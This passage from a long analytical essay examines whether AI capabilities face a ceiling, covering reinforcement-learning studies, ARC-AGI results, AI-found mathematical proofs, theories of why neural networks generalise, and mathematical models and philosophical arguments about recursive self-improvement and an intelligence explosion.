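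Cai and colleagues got past this limit with a little help from a stronger teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised the average score with 256 attempts 9.8 percentage points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So a model can get past its old limit, but in this experiment the new ideas came from the teacher.

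Longer training without a teacher can also extend a model's abilities. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Yue and colleagues had used only 2,000 problems in the experiment that tracked performance during training. Nvidia's starting model failed on some kinds of puzzle however many attempts it had, while the trained model often succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already good, the trained model did no better, or even did worse, when both had many attempts.

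Whether a solution was "already in" the base model is also a matter of degree. A language model gives almost every text some probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would produce almost any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but say their results matter because the base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts.

As problems get longer, the number of attempts needed quickly becomes unrealistic. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It would need about 10^50 attempts to produce the proof. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate to 95% per step, it would succeed about once in 13 attempts. Making a model more reliable can therefore extend what it can do in practice, even if it learns no new kind of step.

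### Do models collapse on hard puzzles?

Apple researchers reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, on four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on moderately difficult puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size.

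Some of this collapse would happen to anyone who makes occasional slips. A tower of n disks needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, and one wrong move spoils the answer. For a solver who gets 99.9% of moves right, the chance of a perfect solution falls quickly:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

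Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out worse problems with the design. The longest answers did not fit within the models' output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models got zero for failing to solve them. When Lawsen asked models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing every move, they did well with 15 disks. Lawsen has said he wrote the reply partly as a joke, but the unsolvable puzzles were a real mistake.

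Some of Apple's findings hold up. As the puzzles got very hard, the models' reasoning got shorter, although it was well below the length limit. The models also did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the researchers gave them the correct method. A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could solve the puzzle in stages. But they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of passengers once the researchers left out unsolvable puzzles.

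The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi is mostly about whether models can follow a long procedure without mistakes, not whether they can go beyond their training data. The puzzle is one of the best known in programming, and its solution appears in many textbooks. So neither failing at ten disks nor writing a program that solves the puzzle shows whether a model can come up with ideas that weren't in its training data.

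### Tests made of unfamiliar problems

The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, try to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need very little outside knowledge, and the organisers keep some of them secret so that nobody can train on them.

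When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, leading AI systems solved only a few per cent of its puzzles, though people could collectively solve all of them. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games that have no instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, and the score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people. Humans can solve every game. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score at release was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

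In September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, each from a different test harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

The first figure is the right one for comparing models, and the second shows what the model could do with better support. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37-point gap must come from the software around it. Someone who saw only the standard score might have mistaken a memory problem for a limit on the model's ability to learn new games.

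These results are good evidence that AI systems can learn rules that were not in their training data. However, the secret games are similar in style to the public ones, which companies can practise on or imitate. The secret games may therefore be more like new examples of a familiar kind of problem than a truly unfamiliar one. The foundation has said it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

### New results in mathematics

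Mathematics provides a stricter test, because training data cannot contain a proof that nobody has found. AI systems produced many new proofs in 2026, but some have been checked much more thoroughly than others. Computers have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was still under review in early November. The results on the Navier–Stokes equations and matrix multiplication are so far only claims by OpenAI.

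OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts in October from one unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, but the company warned that the others could contain errors, so the number of manuscripts doesn't show how many theorems the model proved.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and deserves some of the credit, but mathematicians had tried without Claude for 167 years and failed. OpenAI attributes its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to a model. If that proof passes review, it will be better evidence of what AI can do with less human help.

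None of this refutes the abstraction barrier, because people posed the questions using human concepts, and a computer could check many of the answers. Genewein and colleagues suspect that AI's rapid progress comes from mastering problems of this kind. A model would provide stronger evidence against the barrier if it introduced a new definition that mathematicians adopted because it made other problems easier. That could take years to judge. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group around 1830, but most mathematicians began to use it only decades later.

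### Research without an answer key

In most research, nobody has already stated the exact problem, and no program can check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the results beforehand. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected the agents' results in both cases. The outcome was similar when the researchers tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers.

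The result rests on only two cases, and authors who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. Newer models have also come out since. But the result agrees with METR's November tests, in which models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Both times, models could do the technical work but did not produce research that experts considered worthwhile.

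Models that judge research ideas poorly may have reached a limit on judgment, or they may lack training, since no program can score whether an idea is worthwhile. If they lack training, they should improve once developers find a way to give them feedback on this judgment, even if it comes slowly.

### Which claims survive

Trained systems can solve problems whose answers nobody knew, so the claim that they can't go beyond their data is false in that sense. Reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely in many of the training runs that Yue and colleagues studied, but the Nvidia results count against this as a general rule. AlphaZero's concepts are evidence that neural networks can get concepts from sources other than people.

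The abstraction barrier may still exist in a narrower form. Nobody has yet shown that a system trained mainly on human text can turn raw observations into a new scientific concept as important as force or the curvature of space, and the models trained on old text are too weak to settle whether one could. A much stronger model with a reliable 1911 cutoff would be a better test, but only if researchers also gave equally strong models several chances at other discoveries, because nearly all of Einstein's contemporaries failed to find general relativity with the same evidence he had.

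## Why gradient descent finds structured solutions

Neural networks generalise from far fewer examples than the sample bound in the previous section requires, and nobody fully understands why. An explanation might let researchers calculate the limits of this success. It would have to show why gradient descent so often finds a structured solution, meaning a network that works out its answers by an orderly, reusable procedure, even though the network could have stored the examples instead.

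### Networks that can memorise anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and frogs. They then gave each of the 50,000 training photographs a random label, so a ship might be labeled "frog" and there was no rule left to learn. They trained the same networks again on these random labels.

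| Network | Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | true | 100% | 76.1% |
| Small AlexNet | random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain three-layer network | true | 100% | 52.4% |
| Plain three-layer network | random | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks memorised the random labels of essentially all the training photographs and did no better than guessing on new ones. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. The networks could also memorise labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network got 95.2% of the random training labels right.

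The Inception network has 33 weights for every training image and can memorise anything, so the traditional explanation of generalisation can't apply to it. That explanation is that a model does well on new cases when it is too limited to memorise the old ones. For example, a straight line can't pass through a hundred scattered points, so if it comes close to all of them, the trend is probably real.

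Developers also use methods that discourage memorising, such as shrinking every weight a little at each step (weight decay) and cropping the training images at random. Together, these two methods raised Inception's score on new images from 85.8% to 89.1%, so most of its ability to generalise was there without them.

A great many settings of the weights fit every true label in the training set, and most of them could be useless on new images. The puzzle is why training finds one that works on new images too.

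In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that as a model grows, its errors on new cases often fall, rise until the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then fall again, sometimes to below the earlier minimum. At the peak, there are hardly any ways to fit the data, so the fitted curve has to bend sharply to pass through every noisy point. A larger model can fit the same points in many ways, some of them smoother. Textbooks used to advise enlarging a model only until its errors on new cases began to rise, and following that advice could mean stopping too early to find a larger model that does better.

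### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network does addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which wraps around to 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The model soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

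The network had found a method that uses trigonometry:

1. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the angles x and y of the two inputs using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
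4. It adds up these cosines for the different values of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would be enough with exact arithmetic, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, while the correct answer gets 1. If all five values count equally, the cosines add up to about 1.4 for that wrong answer and 5 for the correct one.

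Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, but its loss fell by 70% when they removed everything else. The training data contained only sums and their answers, so the network had learned the trigonometry without any examples of it.

They also found that the jump in accuracy was less sudden than it looked. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the trigonometric method while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Its accuracy jumped only when it then discarded the memorised answers. But to measure the gradual progress, the researchers had to know which frequencies the finished network would use, and they say they cannot predict when such a jump will happen.

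The networks never generalised on this task without weight decay or something similar. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights, which favours the trigonometric method because it gets the same answers with smaller weights than memorising does. Zhang's image networks did generalise without such regularisation, so one explanation may not cover both cases.

Other kinds of network have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add pictures of numbers relied on the same trigonometric identities. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers got different circuits by changing the training settings, but argues that the circuits are all versions of one abstract method.

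### A preference for simple functions

The most popular explanation is that training tends to produce simple functions, and that this can happen even when the training objective doesn't reward simplicity. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The settings (5, 0), (−1, 3) and (1, 2) all fit perfectly. If gradient descent starts from (0, 0), every step moves along the direction (1, 2), so it ends at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the settings that fit. Zhang and colleagues note that the same is true of linear models generally.

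Real networks are not linear, but they seem to be biased toward simplicity even before training. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied networks with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. There are 2^128 possible functions of this kind. If random weights produced them all equally often, the same function would practically never appear twice, but simple functions such as "always yes" appeared repeatedly. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that this bias can be strong enough to outweigh the vastly greater number of complicated functions. When they weakened the bias by starting with larger random weights, the trained networks generalised worse.

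Simplicity can even provide a guarantee. Choose a coding scheme before looking at the data, and suppose that a trained network gets all m examples right and that its code is K bits long. By the same reasoning as for the earlier sample bound, the network's error on new cases is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has an error of at most 11%. Inception's uncompressed weights take up about 53 million bits, for which the formula gives a useless limit far above 100%. Random labels can't lead to a guarantee either, because 50,000 of them from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces them will almost never compress below that size, for which the formula gives 230%.

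Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University uses guarantees of this kind in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He points out that much simpler models can also fit noise perfectly and still generalise on real data. One example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that increases with the power of x. It can fit any data, but it uses the higher powers only when the data require them. In his view, a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions is enough. He accepts that some features of deep learning are distinctive, such as how well networks learn their own representations of the data.

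In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that the word "simplicity" makes this explanation look more complete than it is. The classical theorems concern a small set of candidate functions and hold whether or not the world is simple. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of a single function, which depends on how one describes it. For example, the curve sin(αx) seems very simple because it has only one adjustable number, but with a suitable α it can match any pattern of yes and no labels on any number of well-chosen points.

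Sterkenburg and colleagues also note that guarantees based on compression are useful only if the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. Real images apparently meet this condition, but the formula doesn't explain why. Perhaps the world is simple in the relevant sense, or people collect and label data in ways that make it simple, or the preference for short functions suits some fields and not others. They don't endorse any of these answers.

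Wilson seems right that there is no paradox in a network fitting its training data perfectly and still generalising. But to find out how far networks can go, we would need the part of the explanation that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing. If gradient descent's preference for structured solutions suits only some fields, networks will do badly in the others, and nobody can yet predict which fields those are.

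### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. The weights at a flat minimum don't have to be very precise, so they take fewer bits to write down, and in this sense flat minima are simpler.

Gradient descent avoids very sharp minima. Near a minimum with curvature h, the loss rises as ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum. One step with step size η changes w to (1 − ηh)w. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training with a step size of 0.01 can't settle where the curvature is above 200. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes experiments in which the curvature rose during training to about 2/η and then stayed there.

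It is less clear that flatness makes networks generalise. In many networks, one can multiply the weights leading into a unit by 10 and divide those leading out of it by 10 without changing any output. The curvature of the loss with respect to the outgoing weights then becomes 100 times greater. Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the same function can therefore be at a flat minimum or a sharp one. Some measures of flatness correct for this, but Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that even these were often poor guides to how well a network generalised. Simon and colleagues list the connection between curvature and generalisation as an open problem.

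### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, looks at the volume of good solutions instead of the curvature at one point. Its central formula gives the "free energy" F of a region of possible weights:

F ≈ nL + λ · ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how complicated the region's solutions are. A learner that applies Bayes' rule to all possible weights favours the region with the lowest F.

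The second term is the negative logarithm of the share of weights the learner can't yet rule out. Suppose the share of weights whose loss is within ε of the best is proportional to ε^λ. With n examples, the learner can tell apart average losses that differ by about 1/n, so the share it can't rule out is about n^(−λ), and the second term is λ · ln n.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², only the point (0, 0) has zero loss, and about 0.008% of all settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss is a²b², any setting where either weight is zero has zero loss, and about 5.6% of settings are below 0.0001. The learning coefficient is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. Both models have two weights, but the second behaves like a simpler model because far more of its settings have a loss near zero. Neural networks have a lot of this redundancy,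 so counting their weights greatly overstates their complexity.

The formula also predicts sudden changes in which solution is learned. Suppose a rough solution has a learning coefficient of 10, and a detailed one has a coefficient of 50 but an average loss 0.01 lower. The formula favours the rough solution until 0.01n exceeds 40 · ln n, at about 43,000 examples, and the detailed one after that. If two solutions fit equally well, as memorising and trigonometry did for the training pairs in modular addition, it favours the one with the lower coefficient.

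However, the formula describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, and it is accurate only when n is large. Gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach the best region. Researchers can only estimate λ for large networks, and they usually do so after training, so the theory is better at describing a trained network than at predicting what training will produce.

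### Is gradient descent needed at all?

If solutions that generalise well take up more of the space of possible weights than those that don't, gradient descent might have little to do with generalisation. One way to test this is guess-and-check, which tries random weights until a set fits the training data. The method is far too slow for real use. If a random network has an even chance of getting each yes/no label right, finding one that fits 100 labels takes about 10^30 guesses. But on tiny datasets, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that networks chosen this way generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

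Yotam Alexander and colleagues studied the question mathematically in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025). They used matrix factorisation, a simplified problem in which a learner tries to reconstruct a hidden matrix from partial measurements by multiplying several matrices together. The hidden matrix has a simple structure that the learner is supposed to discover.

They proved that guess-and-check generalises less well as the matrices get wider, in a case where gradient descent still generalises. Each entry of a wide random product is the sum of many unrelated terms, so the entries look like noise. They also proved that guess-and-check improves as more matrices are multiplied. In a long random product, one direction tends to dominate, which makes the result simple.

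Much of the preference for simplicity can therefore come from the network's design, but in some designs it has to come from gradient descent. These proofs cover a problem much simpler than language modelling, and nobody knows how much the design and gradient descent each contribute in a large language model.

### Problems built from small parts

Tomaso Poggio of MIT has suggested that the world might suit deep networks because of compositional sparsity, which means that a complicated function is built from simpler ones that each depend on only a few variables. To recognise a car, for example, a network could combine edges into wheels and windows, and then combine those into a car.

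A network can need on the order of 10^100 adjustable numbers to approximate an arbitrary smooth function of 100 variables to within 0.1. If the function consists of 99 steps with two inputs each, about 99 × 10², or 9,900, may be enough. Poggio argues that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this form, since a program is a series of small steps. A deep network also works in steps, so a fairly small one can represent any such function.

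Gradient descent can fail to find a good network even when one exists. Suppose each example is a string of 100 binary digits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s at 50 fixed but unknown positions is odd. The rule takes only 49 steps to compute. But a rule with one wrong position is right only half the time, the same as guessing, so the loss gives almost no information about which positions are correct. Gradient descent fails on this problem for any realistic amount of training. A method that treats the examples as equations and solves them can find the positions from little more than 100 examples.

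Some researchers who study the insides of networks also hypothesize that deep learning is a form of program synthesis, an automatic search for a short program that explains the data. If they are right, training is a practical relative of Solomonoff induction. The modular-addition network is the clearest evidence. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues found something similar in an image network, where a car detector combined detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and other detectors reused many of the same parts.

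The hypothesis has big gaps. Nobody has defined the length of a "program" made of continuous weights, or explained how gradient descent could find short programs quickly when every known method of searching through all programs is impractically slow. Researchers have also found very few mechanisms as clean as the one for modular addition, and most of what they see in large networks is messy.

Networks may look messy because we examine them in the wrong way. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple chip running old video games. The methods revealed very little about how the chip worked, even though it was running a program.

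Something similar happened with networks that learned multiplication modulo a prime, which seemed to use all frequencies at once, with no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that earlier researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to addition. The right tool reveals a simple structure in which the network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does.

The trick is easy to see modulo 7, where the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁷. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, which is 3. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

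But hidden structure can't explain every case. If researchers treat everything that looks messy as a program they haven't decoded yet, no observation could count against the hypothesis.

### The case against orderly mechanisms

Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, doubts that training builds orderly mechanisms. In a 2024 essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he replaced neural networks with much simpler systems made of small grids of rules, and trained them by making random changes and keeping those that didn't make the results worse. The systems learned their tasks, but he couldn't find any understandable design in the results. He compares training to building a wall from irregular stones, where the builder picks stones that happen to fit and there is no further explanation for each stone's shape.

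The modular-addition network is a counterexample to the strongest version of Wolfram's view. Different networks also often develop similar internal representations, which is a problem for his view because two builders who picked irregular stones at random would be unlikely to build the same wall. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that as language models improve, their representations become more like those of image models, but they also report that the similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

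Akarsh Kumar and colleagues raise a different worry in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers used gradient descent to train the others to draw the same pictures.

The two kinds of network produced nearly identical pictures but were very different inside. In the Picbreeder skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make one eye wink without changing the rest. In the trained version, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues say networks like the trained one have "fractured entangled representations". They suspect that large models have them too, and that this harms creativity, further learning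 and generalisation to unfamiliar cases.

If Kumar and colleagues are right, a model could have perfect test scores and still be a poor starting point for anything new. But a network trained on one picture gets no evidence that mouths open, whereas the Picbreeder networks had produced many different pictures before they produced skulls. Large models train on billions of varied examples, which might lead them to more orderly representations. Kumar and colleagues have shown that good performance does not guarantee good internal structure, but not that the problem limits large models.

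### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to emerge and to resemble physics. Their "learning mechanics" would predict overall quantities such as the loss without explaining every weight, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Researchers can measure everything that happens inside a network during training, while scientists in most fields can't observe their subjects so completely.

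They point to some early successes. Theorists can exactly solve the mathematics of simplified networks that lack the non-linear operations that make real networks hard to analyse. The solutions show that these simplified networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, much as real networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Theorists have also found a way of scaling the settings that keeps the best step size for training nearly constant, though it normally changes with a network's width. Developers can therefore find a good step size on a small network and use it for a large one.

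Critics reply that the theory has mostly explained what practitioners already knew, and that trial and error or a much cruder model could have produced the rule for step sizes. They also point out that learning mechanics would not reveal which method a particular network has learned, so it would explain only part of deep learning. Others think the main thing missing is a theory of data.

Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary and include it in their programme. They answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by saying that the large networks most worth studying are recent. They make a good case that some useful theory will emerge. Whether we will learn anything about limits from it is much less certain, since their list of open problems includes whether networks favour simplicity in any precise sense.

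### What the missing theory means for a ceiling

The lack of a theory is not evidence that deep learning is about to stop improving. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 how efficient a heat engine could possibly be. In modern terms, the maximum is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the two temperatures are measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 450 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most a third of that heat into work, however clever its design. The earliest engines managed about 1% or less, so they had a great deal of headroom. The formula also shows how to raise the limit, which is to use hotter steam. Nobody has anything like this for learning.

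Developers have only the fitted curves of scaling laws, and Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict how steep these curves will be in realistic cases. Small differences in steepness greatly change how much compute is needed. If the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, halving it takes about a million times as much compute. With an exponent of −0.06, it takes about 100,000 times as much.

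We also have no theory that predicts how far a fitted curve will hold. The exponent might rise or fall at a scale nobody has tried. Predictions of a plateau and of steady progress are both extrapolations, and nobody can derive either from how networks learn. A long record of accurate fits is a reason to expect the curve to hold for the next few-fold increase in compute, but a much weaker reason to expect it to hold for a millionfold increase.

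Simon and colleagues call predicting the exponents in advance a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws. A theory would pass if researchers could use it to calculate a network's loss curve before training, given the network's specification and measurements of the text. It should also predict when the curve will bend, because a theory that only predicts a straight line adds little to extrapolating from past results. To find the floor of the loss, it would have to separate the irreducible loss from the loss due to the type of network.

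To predict what models will be able to do, the theory would have to predict not only the loss but also when a model will start to solve a particular kind of problem. In modular addition, accuracy jumped after about 10,000 passes, and Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump only after it had happened. Predicting it would mean calculating its timing from the size of the network, the weight decay and the number of examples.

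To prove that present methods have a ceiling, researchers would have to identify problems that gradient descent can't learn with any realistic amount of data and compute, and show that work people care about, such as scientific research, depends on solving them. The odd-or-even problem with 50 unknown positions is a good candidate, but nobody has shown that much research depends on problems like it. An AI system might also get around such a limit by writing a program that solves the equations.

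## Diminishing returns and self-improvement

So far, people have done most of the work of improving AI. If AI systems take over that work, each improvement could help produce the next, and progress could keep speeding up until it nears a ceiling. Progress could also slow down long before reaching a ceiling, because good ideas get harder to find.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A stand for an AI system's ability, and suppose that the rate of improvement depends on A:

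dA/dt = k · A^r

Here k sets overall speed, and r sets how strongly ability feeds back into progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes this as a common way to model AI that improves AI. If r is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate of improvement. The rate less than doubles if r is below 1 and more than doubles if r is above 1.

Suppose ability starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so that it initially grows by 10% a year whatever r is. The solutions for three values of r are:

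- r = ½: A = (1 + 0.05t)²
- r = 1: A = e^(0.1t)
- r = 2: A = 1 / (1 − 0.1t)

| Years | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

With r = ½, growth slows in percentage terms, and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Ability still passes any level in the end, so even these diminishing returns don't create a ceiling. With r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 6.9 years. With r = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25. These times add up to 10 years, so ability passes every finite level before year 10. For any r above 1, the solution is

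A = 1 / (1 − (r − 1)kt)^(1/(r − 1))

which reaches infinity at t = 1/((r − 1)k).

Nobody expects a real system to become infinitely capable, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point. One reason is that improvements come in rounds, and each round takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which computers design faster computers and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the rest take one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if a doubling can never take less than a week, only eight fit, and ability stays finite. It could still grow faster than any exponential.

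The choice of scale matters here too. The average time a system works between mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making them, even if it has gained no new skills.

### A ceiling that early progress can't reveal

We can add a ceiling K to the equation with one more factor:

dA/dt = k · A^r · (1 − A/K)

The new factor is close to 1 while ability is far below K, and it falls to zero as ability approaches K. At A = 1, the growth rate is 0.99k if the ceiling is 100 and 0.9999k if it is 10,000. The two rates differ by less than 1%, although one ceiling is a hundred times the other. METR's confidence interval for one model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so no current measurement could detect the difference.

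| Ability | Growth rate with K = 100, compared with no ceiling | Growth rate with K = 10,000, compared with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 90 | 10% | 99.1% |

With r = 2 and k = 0.1 as before, ability after five years is 1.97 under the lower ceiling and 2.00 under the higher one. The system with the lower ceiling reaches 50 after about 10.3 years, and by then the other has passed 5,000.

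The warning could come even later. If the extra factor were 1 − (A/K)^10, progress would have slowed by only 0.1% when the system was halfway to its ceiling.

In this equation, r determines how quickly ability rises and K determines where it stops. An explosion could therefore end slightly above human ability, and a slow process could end far above it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several ceilings that might stop an explosion early, such as the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network or a lack of training data for some skills. The levels where reinforcement-learning curves flatten are ceilings of this kind, since each applies to one model and one training method. Genewein and colleagues also expect an S-shaped curve eventually, but say nobody knows when the slowdown would begin.

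### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) shows that "intelligence explosion" is one of the few terms for this process that caught on.

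The philosopher David Chalmers later made the argument more precise. Eliezer Yudkowsky studied how much further improvement a system gets from each improvement to itself, and defended a fast version of the argument against the economist Robin Hanson in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The argument needs four premises:

1. People will build an AI system that is better than they are at designing AI.
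2. That system will be able to design a better one.
3. Each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.
4. The cycle can repeat quickly and many times before anything stops it.

If all four are true, AI will soon far surpass people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI might reach roughly human intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about growth beyond that point.

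The claim that a system could design a better one seems fairly safe, because people already build machines that outperform them. The best chess programs, for example, play far better than the programmers who wrote them. Yampolskiy offers an informal proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He reasons that if a program can write a version of itself that solves a harder problem, it could already solve that problem. But this treats everything a system might eventually build as something it can already do, which would mean that people in 1800 could already fly to the Moon.

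Proportionality is much more doubtful. If each generation of AI improves on the last by 10%, then after 50 generations the system is about 117 times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, no later system is more than about 21% better than the first. Self-improvement then has a low ceiling, even if far more intelligent systems are possible.

Chalmers supports proportionality with the example of Alan Turing. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing's work produced the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent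 than Turing without designing anything like a computer. Both objections to Chalmers's evidence seem right to me, but they don't show that proportionality is false.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as the design effort applied to a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. He supposes that effort rises in proportion to intelligence I and that difficulty falls as 1/I. The rate is then proportional to I², which is the growth equation with r = 2. He cites Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as evidence that difficulty falls, assuming that chipmakers achieved it with roughly constant effort. Thorstad shows that their research effort actually rose enormously.

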